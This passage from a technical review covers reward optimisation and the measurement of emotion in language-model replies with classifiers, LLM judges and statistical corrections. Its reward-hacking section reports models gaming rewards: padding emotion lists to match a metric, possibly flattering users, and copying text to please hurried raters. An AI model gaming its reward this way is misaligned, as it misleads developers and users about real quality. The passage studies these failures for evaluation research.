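Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model can safely move from the original, given the number of human comparisons behind its reward.

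These curves come from general reward models, and the "true" score in Gao and colleagues' study also comes from a model. An emotion classifier would probably reach its turning point sooner, because the researchers trained their proxies on replies from the same model they later optimised, while a public emotion classifier is trained on Reddit comments or tweets, which differ from a language model's replies even before optimisation begins.

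### Gaming an emotion score

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in a way that its developers didn't intend. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case involving emotions. The model receives a short video and lists the emotions of the person in it, without being limited to a fixed set of words. Its reward came from a word-matching metric, not a classifier. The metric compares the model's list with a list based on human labels and treats synonyms as the same word.

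Because the reward didn't penalize extra synonyms and every new word might match, the model learned to write long lists. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for any list longer than the human one. They tried three versions of the penalty, and the table shows the effect of each if people listed two emotions and the model listed eight.

| Penalty (m words from the model, h from people) | Reward multiplied by | Benchmark score |
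|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| ln h / ln m | 0.33 | 68.05 |
| h / m | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (m − h + 1) | 0.14 | 67.44 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, although training with the strictest one made the reward deteriorate. Oddly, under the mildest penalty, the model gets no reward for naming two emotions if people listed just one, because ln h is then 0.

The benchmark used the same metric as the reward, and the model that padded its lists scored highest, so anyone comparing the four models by that score alone would have chosen the one that exploited the metric. The padding contributed little to the overall gain, though. The score before reinforcement learning was 62.52, so the model with the mildest penalty kept nearly all of the improvement. Lian and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty because it limited the gains. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),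 a later paper on the same system, reports the same long lists and the same remedy.

Developers of empathetic chatbots have to consider this risk too. *RLVER* (2025) describes a model trained on the emotion scores of simulated users. Writing longer replies is an obvious way to game such scores, but the best version's replies were at first shorter than those of the version it was compared with, and grew longer only after it had started to outperform that version. *RLVER* concludes that the model had developed "a genuinely empathetic style". The evidence rules out length as the main shortcut early in training, but not other shortcuts, such as flattering users or agreeing with everything they say, which need not make replies longer.

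Many recent projects get their rewards from language models that judge replies rather than from emotion classifiers. *Echo-N1* (2025) uses such models for two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human, and lists preventing reward hacking as a requirement for the whole reward system. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another weakness in scoring every turn by the same written criteria. A user may need reassurance at first and practical advice later, so a model rewarded for reassurance at every turn could become less helpful as a conversation goes on. A classifier with a fixed target emotion has the same weakness.

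### Why the classifier can't also be the test

After training, a high score from the same classifier shows only that the optimisation worked, not that the replies express the emotion. In the selection example, the classifier scores all 105 kept replies as warm, including the 45 that aren't. Its false positive rate was 5% among the original replies but is 100% among the kept ones, because a cold reply was kept only if it was misclassified as warm. Error rates measured before selection or training therefore can't be used to correct the result afterwards.

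In some experiments this circularity is deliberate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a popular method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. To test it, the researchers had GPT-2 write four completions for each of 25,000 film review openings, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. Scores from a RoBERTa sentiment classifier determined which completion in each pair counted as better, and the same classifier then measured success. People didn't rate these reviews. Their ratings weren't needed for a fair comparison of how efficiently different methods raise the classifier's score, because the experiment treated that score as the truth by definition. *SparsePO* (2024) also uses one sentiment classifier both to build the training pairs and to score the results.

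Neither experiment can show that the reviews became more positive to a reader. The DPO researchers replaced the default models with larger ones partly because they found the first classifier's rewards "somewhat inaccurate", a judgement that requires some standard other than the classifier itself.

A common improvement is to score the results with a second classifier that was not used in training. *Mix and Match* (2022) uses a classifier to guide a model's writing. That classifier naturally gives high scores to text it helped produce, so the paper reports accuracy from external classifiers as well as from the guiding one.

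How much a second classifier helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second has the same sensitivity (0.60) and false positive rate (0.05) on ordinary replies, and it scores the 105 replies that the first one kept.

| | Errors unrelated to the first classifier's | Mostly the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Warm replies flagged (of 60) | 36 | 54 |
| Other replies flagged (of 45) | 2 | 36 |
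| Share of all 105 flagged | 36% | 86% |

In the middle column, a researcher can recover the true figure of about 57% by applying the earlier formula for the flagged share, (0.36 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05). In the last column, the second classifier's results appear to confirm that most replies are warm. The same formula would give 147% there, which is impossible and so at least shows that the old error rates no longer apply.

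Two classifiers trained on the same data are likely to resemble the last column. The second classifier can catch texts that exploit a peculiarity of one network, such as a string of symbols that happens to produce a high logit, but it will probably miss errors that both classifiers learned from the labels. If both treat the word "love" as a sign of affection in any context, a chatbot trained to sound affectionate can score well on both by using the word more often.

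Classifiers trained on different data offer a stronger check, but their agreement isn't conclusive. *Attribute Alignment (2021)* reports that two sentiment classifiers trained on separate datasets gave similar verdicts on generated text. However, both datasets consist of film reviews, and the text generator learned from labelled examples, not from either classifier's scores, so it had no opportunity to exploit their errors.

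Classifiers can also mislabel text that has broken down. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested a method that works backwards from a classifier to produce restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, cuisine and tense. The standard classifier for this task tends to fall back on a default label when text is degraded, so its accuracy figures can't be taken at face value. The paper therefore added Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge, which found that the texts had an average of 0.80 of the three requested features, below the 1.2 or so expected by chance. None of the 20 texts was a fluent review. Nine were jumbles of words or characters, and the other eleven had drifted to other subjects, such as city news.

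Human ratings avoid many of these problems, but a model can also learn to exploit the people who rate it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using 60,000 human judgements, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspect that raters who had to work quickly used copied text as an easy sign of accuracy. They also warn against evaluating a model with the same raters who trained it, since high marks may only show that the model has learned their habits.

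## Is a prompted large language model a better judge?

A researcher who distrusts the public classifiers can instead describe the task to a large language model and ask it for a label, which requires no labelled training examples. In a November 2026 comparison, good LLM judges beat classifiers trained on a different dataset and came close, on average, to classifiers trained on the test dataset. On some datasets, though, either the judges or the classifiers trained on that dataset were far ahead.

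### How a language model labels a text

Inoshita and colleagues wrote a typical prompt for four language models. They told each model that it was an annotation assistant, listed the 28 GoEmotions labels, and asked for every label that applied, or neutral if no emotion did. The model had to reply with only a list of labels. They put the comment in a second message. A researcher studying conversations can add the earlier turns, since these models accept far more than RoBERTa's 512 tokens. In the dispute experiment described earlier, however, the extra turns improved GPT-4o's results only slightly.

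Other papers use different prompts. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer only yes or no to whether a passage primarily expresses one named emotion. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) had one rate emotional intensity from 1 (purely factual) to 7 (overwhelming).

The options in a prompt restrict a judge just as a label inventory restricts a classifier. Ghafouri and Ferrara had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash relay social media posts through chains of 100 steps, with each step passing on the important parts of the previous version. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B then judged the results. For a post expressing disgust at a former employer, the judge labelled 4% of the versions as disgust and 61% as hope after 100 steps. It could choose only anger, anxiety, joy, hope or disgust, and it rated the same texts 4.09 on a scale of pleasantness where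 4 means neutral or mixed. With a neutral option, it might have labelled fewer of them as hope. However, its separate ratings of hope also rose, from 1.4 to 3.0 out of 5, so the list of options doesn't explain the whole change.

Unlike a classifier, a language model can also give a label that isn't on the list. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* tested seven fairly small open models on GoEmotions comments. When the prompt didn't list the labels, about 19% to 49% of the answers matched none of them. For example, the smallest model answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment by someone who loved another user's flair, where the gold label is "love". Listing the labels cut unmatched answers to below 3% for five of the seven models, and the best macro F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Stronger models rarely have this problem. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion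 Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave only 9 unusable answers in 50,532 requests.

A judge normally answers with a word, not a score. Researchers who need a score can ask the model for a number, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. They can also read the probabilities the model assigns to each label's words, if the provider reveals them. In September and October 2026, developers released several decision models, which take a question and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each.

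### How judges compare with trained classifiers

Piccolo and colleagues compared language models and decision models with trained classifiers on ten collections of social media texts in five languages. Each text had a gold label of joy, sadness, anger or fear. The table shows macro F1 for GPT-6 Luna, the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, and XLM-EMO, a multilingual emotion classifier. The average leaves out two datasets that overlap with XLM-EMO's original training data.

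| System | GoEmotions | BRIGHTER (German) | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| XLM-EMO, trained further on the same dataset | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| XLM-EMO, trained further on another dataset | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| XLM-EMO as published | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for a researcher without labelled texts, and GPT-6 Luna is six to eight points ahead of both. On average, it is one point behind the classifier trained on the same dataset. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero, but the test couldn't rule out a deficit of nearly five points. The average is also a poor guide to any particular source, since the study's estimate for a new dataset ranges from 29 points behind the trained classifier to 26 points ahead.

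GPT-6 Luna's poor result on GoEmotions probably has a lot to do with how the labels define "joy". Piccolo and colleagues used the kind of merged labels described earlier, which count approval, desire and caring as joy. A classifier trained on the merged labels can learn this convention, but a judge has only its instructions and the ordinary meaning of the word. Jev, a decision model with about the same average score as GPT-6 Luna, labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" comments as anger and 169 as sadness. A classifier trained on GoEmotions labelled 126 as anger and 40 as sadness.

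A trained classifier also scores higher when it repeats the raters' mistakes, as described earlier, so its lead on GoEmotions comes partly from having learned those raters' errors. Determining which system reads the comments better would require new readers. On BRIGHTER, where the judge scored much higher, the classifier had only 1,388 training texts. But the judge had no clear advantage on two Italian datasets of similar size, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain its lead on BRIGHTER.

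Piccolo and colleagues removed neutral texts and texts with several of the four emotions, so no system had to decide whether a text was emotional at all. In that important respect, the test was easier than most real applications. But they also turned off GPT-6 Luna's reasoning, the step-by-step working such models can do before answering, which may have lowered its score.

Judges prompted without examples do worse when the list of labels is longer. *Quantifying the Affective Gap* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 1,000 sentences with 13 labels. Each model matched the dataset's label on 38% to 40% of the sentences, which the researchers interpret as a shared ceiling for models prompted without examples. Unreliable labels in the dataset could produce the same ceiling, so the models may be better than these figures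 suggest. Macro F1 varied much more, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.36 for Gemini. The researchers attribute Claude's low score to a tendency to favour some labels.

*Semantically Enriching Investor Micro-blogs for Opinion-Aware Emotion Analysis* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for RoBERTa on investors' short posts. GPT-5 recognised positive emotion fairly well, but its F1 for disgust was only 0.06.

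Meinert and Koufakou (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, compared a Llama model with published results for a RoBERTa classifier on a benchmark of several datasets. Without examples in the prompt, Llama consistently did worse than RoBERTa. Adding a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting) improved Llama's results substantially on several datasets but not on all of them. The examples may show the model how a dataset's annotators distinguish between two labels, which a classifier learns from thousands of examples.

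Researchers can also train the language model itself. In *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026), a trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rated emotional intensity better than every untrained model in the comparison. It was also better at recognising when an emotion was absent, for nearly all the emotions tested. Piccolo and colleagues tested a decision model built from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B, and its extra training raised macro F1 by ten points. Much of the gap between judges and classifiers therefore seems to come from training on suitable examples, not from the type of model.

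### Do judges disagree where people do?

Inoshita and colleagues tested four language models on the same 2,000 GoEmotions comments as SamLowe's classifier. They gave each model every comment 40 times, at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They then compared the distribution of each model's answers with the raters' choices.

The measure was again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If pₖ is label k's share of the raters' choices, qₖ is its share of the model's answers and mₖ is the average of the two, then:

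JSD = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

Suppose two of three raters choose "anger" and one chooses "neutral". A model that answers "anger" all 40 times has a divergence of 0.19, even though it always picks the majority label. A model that always answers "annoyance" has the maximum divergence of 1, although most people would consider annoyance close to anger.

The table compares the four judges with SamLowe's classifier. The last column shows how strongly a model's uncertainty about a comment correlated with the raters' disagreement.

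| Model | Average divergence | Correlation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SamLowe's classifier | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The comparison favours SamLowe's classifier because it was trained on most of the comments. A second panel of people would differ from the first, so a divergence of 0 isn't a realistic target.

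Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which asked for all the labels that apply, whereas the GoEmotions raters had to be reasonably confident of each one. Inoshita and colleagues report how much more or less often each model chose each label than the raters did. Summed over all 28 labels, the differences are +0.57 for GPT-5.4 mini, +0.76 for Claude Haiku and +1.00 for Llama, so these three evidently chose more labels per comment than people did. The total is only +0.12 for Qwen3-8B, which matched the raters most closely. Stricter instructions might have brought the other three closer to the raters.

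GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku and Llama overused disapproval more than any other label. They chose it 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose neutral 4 to 14 points less often. A researcher who used them to estimate how common each emotion is would greatly overestimate disapproval.

Recalibration, which fitted an increasing function for each label using some of the comments as labelled examples, reduced these three models' divergence by only 12% to 14% and slightly increased Qwen3-8B's. None of the recalibrated models came near the classifier's divergence of 0.30.

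The judges' strengths also resembled those of the classifiers. All four matched people well on gratitude (correlations of 0.63 to 0.76) and hardly at all on nervousness (0.06 to 0.13). They generally did better on emotions that people tend to express in obvious words.

These were small or inexpensive models. GPT-6 Luna is newer, but Piccolo and colleagues compared it with single gold labels, so their comparison can't show whether it reflects the spread of human opinion any better.

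### When the judges agree with one another

Some researchers use several language models and accept a label only if all of them agree. Reichman and colleagues did this to find passages with a clear emotion in Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Classifiers first proposed passages and an emotion for each. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B then judged whether each passage mainly expressed that emotion. To check these judgments, the researchers asked three people the same kind of question about 1,350 passages, half of which the models had accepted.

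| Emotion | All three models agreed | All three people agreed | The two majorities agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 85.2% | 62.6% | 58.1% |
| Joy | 90.0% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Sadness | 78.7% | 80.7% | 53.3% |
| Sarcasm | 94.0% | 24.7% | 57.3% |

Two majorities decided by coin toss would agree half the time, so 58.1% agreement is poor. If both groups said yes to about half of the passages, Cohen's kappa would be only 0.16.

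Reichman and colleagues consider the models comparable to people because the models' majority matched the human majority on 58% of passages, close to the 63% on which all three people agreed. But when three people split on a yes-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees. On average, two people therefore agreed on about 75% of passages, and two models on about 90%. The 58% match between the models' majority and the human majority is much lower than the 75% agreement between two people.

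The problem is clearest for sadness, where the people mostly agreed with each other and so did the models, but the two majorities matched barely more often than coin tosses would. For sarcasm, the people were unanimous on about 25% of passages, the rate expected from three coin tosses. The models were unanimous on 94%, which would make sarcasm look like the easiest label to a researcher who had only their votes.

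The researchers also report that the two majorities agreed on 65.8% of the passages where the models were unanimous, and they treat unanimity as a useful sign of confidence. The 65.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because it implies only 14% agreement on the remaining passages. It would fit if it covered only the passages that all three models had accepted. In that case, most readers did not see the intended emotion in about a third of those passages. However, the task was difficult, because the classifiers had already picked every passage as a likely example.

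As with a second classifier, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right if they share the same errors. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-no question correctly for 80% of texts. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of the texts and are right on 98% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every text but are still right on only 80%. Language models learn from much of the same writing and then go through similar further training, so they probably share many of their errors.

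### Repeatability, cost and updates

A downloaded classifier gives the same text the same scores each time, but a commercial language model may not. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated their queries, GPT-6 Luna changed 4.6% of its answers, though its overall macro F1 stayed almost the same. Changing the wording and the order of the options typically moved its macro F1 by only about a point. The small Qwen3.5-2B's score moved by about seven points, and the model tended to choose the first option. On a dataset of 163 texts, its best and worst prompts were 31 points apart.

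Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether GPT-OSS-20B gave repeatable ratings before using it as a judge. They wrote five versions of a post about a new job, each more emotional than the last, and had the model rate the intensity of each one 20 times. They then repeated the test with all five versions in a single prompt.

| Version | Mean rating alone | Standard deviation alone | Standard deviation together |
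|---|---|---|---|
| Very low emotion | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Low | 2.90 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 3.60 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High | 4.10 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| Very high | 5.95 | 2.11 | 0.22 |

The average ratings rise in the intended order, but a single rating can be badly wrong. The most emotional version, which begins "I'M SHAKING", received ratings with a mean of 5.95 and a standard deviation of 2.11. On a scale that stops at 7, those ratings must include at least one 1, the rating for purely factual text. When the judge rated the versions together, its ratings varied much less, though a post's rating may then depend on the posts around it.

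In the main experiment, the same judge gave the same five posts average ratings 0.3 to 0.95 points higher than in this check. That matters little for the study's main result, because the rating of the most emotional post fell much further, from 6.75 to 3.65 after 100 steps, and people who read relayed texts also found them less moving. But if two chatbots differed by half a point on such a scale, the judge's instability could be the reason. Repeating the ratings also can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

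Cost is no longer a strong argument for classifiers if the texts are short. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Luna costs about $20 per million texts. With a typical response time of 1.1 seconds and 16 requests at once, a million texts would take about 19 hours, compared with about six for SamLowe's classifier on an ordinary processor. OpenAI's decision endpoint, which runs on the same model, was just as accurate and about five times faster. Asking repeated questions multiplies the cost. Inoshita and colleagues put the cost of their 640,000 answers at about $400.

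Updates are a more serious problem for long studies. Piccolo and colleagues first used Jev under the name "jev-latest", which refers to the provider's current version, and later requested the same version by its number. Someone who tracked anger in a chatbot's replies for a year with a "latest" judge couldn't tell a change in the chatbot from a change in the judge. Using a version number prevents this until the provider withdraws that version. Researchers can download and keep open models, as they can with classifiers.

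### Labels that no classifier has

The clearest advantage of an LLM judge is that researchers can define their own labels. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Claude and Qwen models rated emotional-support replies on Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, three labels that no standard emotion classifier has. The models' ratings agreed well with the average of two experts' ratings, with weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72. For Endorse, the two experts agreed less closely with each other, at 0.40. The researchers caution that this doesn't make the models better than the experts, because averaging two experts removes some of their individual variation.

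A judge can also rate how strong an emotion is, which a classifier's score doesn't measure. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate the emotional expressiveness of texts by three language models on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with those of two people, with 0.89 for surprise and 0.57 for sadness. The sample had only ten responses per emotion. If that means ten texts in total for sadness, the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the judge can rate sadness well.

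### When the judge and the author are related

A language model that judges AI-written text may be the same model that wrote it, or a closely related one. Two models from one company have probably learned to associate similar wording with warmth, so one may overrate the warmth of the other's text. Ghafouri and Ferrara reduced this risk by using an OpenAI model to judge text from a Google model.

A high correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out such a bias. If GPT-4o added ten points to the warmth of every reply by an OpenAI model, its correlation with human ratings of those replies would stay the same. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* compares GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This can expose a bias that only one of them has, but not one they share, such as a preference for the polished style of AI writing over the way people write.

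To measure the bias, human readers and judges from both families must rate the same replies. The table gives made-up warmth ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rated by | Replies by model A | Replies by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge related to A | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Judge related to B | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Readers | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Readers find the two models equally warm. The first judge overrates A by 0.6 points and B by 0.1, so it favours its relative, A, by 0.5 points. The second judge favours its relative, B, by only 0.1. Without the readers' ratings, a researcher would see that the judges disagree about which model is warmer, but couldn't tell which judge was more biased.

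## How can a study check and correct the labels?

In the last example, only the readers' ratings showed which judge was biased. A study that uses an emotion classifier also needs human labels on its own texts. With enough of these labels, researchers can measure the classifier's errors and correct the results.

### Labelling a target sample

A researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot's replies are fearful needs to define "fearful" before anyone labels a reply. A human writer can say what they felt, but a chatbot's replies come with no such reliable account, so the researcher usually has to choose between the emotion the words express and the emotion a reader perceives in the writer. The question for the labellers has to match that choice. Labellers will answer "Does this reply sound frightened?" and "Would this reply frighten you?" differently for a calm warning about carbon monoxide.

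The researcher then draws a target sample, a random selection of the replies under study. If the study compares several models, prompts or training stages, each needs its own sample because the classifier's error rates may differ between them. The sample includes replies that the classifier did not flag, because labelling only the flagged ones, though faster, would miss every fearful reply that the classifier overlooked.

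Several people should label each reply without knowing which model wrote it or what label the classifier gave it. Shuffling the replies and removing the models' names helps, though a distinctive style may still reveal the model. The researcher should also report agreement separately for each emotion and model. If kappa is 0.6 for one model's replies and 0.3 for another's, reporting only the average of 0.45 hides how doubtful the second set of labels is.

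Suppose people label 500 replies from one chatbot, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Not fearful | 24 | 466 | 490 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

The sensitivity is 6 of 10, or 0.60, and the false positive rate is 24 of 490, or 4.9%. Because the sample has only ten fearful replies, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is wide, from about 31% to 83%. The interval for the false positive rate is much narrower, from 3.3% to 7.2%.

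Researchers should set the threshold on one part of the sample and test it on another, to avoid overstating the classifier's accuracy. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou chose the thresholds for BRIGHTER on 115 texts and tested them on 2,765 others. Splitting the sample above in half would leave only about five fearful replies in each part. The researcher could instead divide it into five parts, test each part with a threshold chosen on the other four, and combine the results, or could fix the threshold before looking at any labels.

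### Working backwards from the flagged share

Now suppose the classifier flags 6.1% of another 10,000 replies by the same chatbot. If q is the flagged share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, solving the earlier formula for the true share, p, gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.60 and f = 0.05, p is 0.011/0.55, or 2%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

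The method needs no new labels if s and f are already known. With 10,000 scored replies, the margin of error would be only about 0.9 percentage points. But the estimate is very sensitive to f when the emotion is rare. If f were 4% instead of 5%, the same flagged share would give an estimate of 3.8%, and if f were 6%, the estimate would be 0.2%.

Researchers usually have to estimate s and f, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as:

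Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of scored replies, and m and r are the numbers of fearful and non-fearful replies in the labelled sample. With the counts above, the estimate is 2.2% and its 95% margin of error is 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, even though the sample contains 490 replies that aren't fearful.

Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false positive rate came from an earlier validation study with only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. Without that one false positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%.

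The estimate also becomes unstable when s and f are close together. If they are equal, the classifier flags the same share of texts however common the emotion is, and the formula divides by zero. With s = 0.20, f = 0.10 and a true share of 2%, underestimating f as 0.09 would raise the estimate to 11%.

If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the missing signal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss all of ten real problems about 11% of the time, so finding no flags is weak evidence about how many there were. The paper also warns against applying a sensitivity measured on one unit to another. A sensitivity measured on single sentences therefore can't correct the share of replies that an emotion classifier flags.

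### Why each model needs its own error rates

Reusing values of s and f measured on other text can produce impossible results. If f is 3% on the new replies but the researcher assumes 5%, a true share of 2% comes out as −1.6%. Errors that give believable numbers are more dangerous because they are harder to notice.

In the earlier example of two equally angry chatbots, the classifier had a false positive rate of 5% on model A's replies and 10% on model B's. The table shows what happens if a researcher measures the error rates only on model A.

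| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Corrected with model A's rates | 2.0% | 10.9% |

The shared correction nearly doubles the false gap, from 4.9 to 8.9 points, because it subtracts the same f for both models and divides the gap by s − f, which is less than 1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with LLM judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. The judges graded answers by Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

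| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

For this judge, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The result was already in the wrong direction, and using the same correction for both models therefore made it much worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

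On maths questions, the judge's error rates for the two models looked more alike, and the interval for the difference in s − f included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

Even within one study, the error rates may vary from text to text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen estimate to correct an LLM's decisions about whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had raised similar points. The sensitivity was 61 of 70 and the false positive rate was 3 of 94. The correction assumes that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs, as the paper acknowledges. With only three false positives, the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%,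 and this uncertainty matters a great deal if similar pairs are rare.

The same study calculated its intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are related. A chatbot study with several replies to each prompt should likewise resample prompts rather than single replies, or its intervals will probably be too narrow.

### Adding back the average error

A simpler correction doesn't require s or f. It starts with the flagged share in the large collection and adds the average difference between the human labels and the classifier's labels in the target sample:

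p = q + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)

Here n is the number of labelled replies. For reply i, yᵢ is 1 if people labelled it fearful and 0 if not, and cᵢ is 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if not. In the example, people found 10 fearful replies and the classifier flagged 30, so the average difference is −20/500, or −4 percentage points. The corrected share is 6.1% − 4.0% = 2.1%.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The estimator is unbiased however poor the classifier is, provided the labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of text.

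The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 · √(σ²₍y−c₎/n + σ²₍c₎/N)

The first variance is for the differences in the sample, and the second is for the classifier's labels on the N other replies. The classifier made 28 errors in the sample, 24 false flags and 4 misses, so the variance of the differences is 28/500 − 0.04² = 0.0544. With N = 10,000, the margin is 2.1 points.

Adding the 10,000 classifier labels made the estimate less precise. The 500 human labels alone include ten fearful replies, which gives an estimate of 2.0% with a margin of error of 1.2 points. The differences between the classifier's labels and the human labels vary more than the human labels themselves, because the classifier made 28 errors and only 10 replies are fearful. For a rare emotion, the difference estimator helps only if the classifier makes fewer errors than there are texts with the emotion.

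Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

p = ȳ + λ(q − c̄)

Here ȳ is the share of the sample that people labelled fearful, and c̄ is the share that the classifier flagged. Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting λ = 0 leaves the classifier out. In this example, the variance is lowest when λ is about 0.18. The table compares the methods.

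| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 6.1% | 0.47 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 1.23 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2% | 3.70 |
| Difference estimator | 2.1% | 2.10 |
| Difference estimator, best weight | 2.0% | 1.16 |

The uncorrected share has the smallest margin of error but is by far the worst estimate, because the margin covers only random error, not the classifier's systematic errors. Even with optimal weighting, adding the classifier's labels barely improves on the estimate from the human labels alone.

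The same estimate can be calculated from the rates of fearful replies among flagged and unflagged replies, which were 20% and 0.85% in the sample. Applying these rates to the large collection, where 6.1% of replies were flagged, gives 0.061 × 20% + 0.939 × 0.85%, or 2.0%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-no labels in large samples, this approach is as precise as the best-weighted difference estimator. They also prove that the plain difference estimator is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen less precise still, when all the methods use the same labelled sample.

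One test of the methods used comparisons between pairs of chatbots that people had voted on. The methods were given labels from two LLM judges and the human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons. In three of six cases, 90% intervals from the judge's uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate. Intervals from the weighted method contained it about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't appear to have saved any human work in this test.

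In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted method correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval. Such corrections can still fail when the judge is very poor.

They also treat the human labels as correct. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of the calm replies as fearful, a study would estimate the share of fearful replies at about 3% when the true share was 2%, and researchers could not detect the error from the classifier's labels.

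### When a classifier saves labels

In Chen, Guo and Li (2026), *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the authors give a useful rule of thumb. With a large unlabelled collection, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones. For yes-no labels, this is:

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

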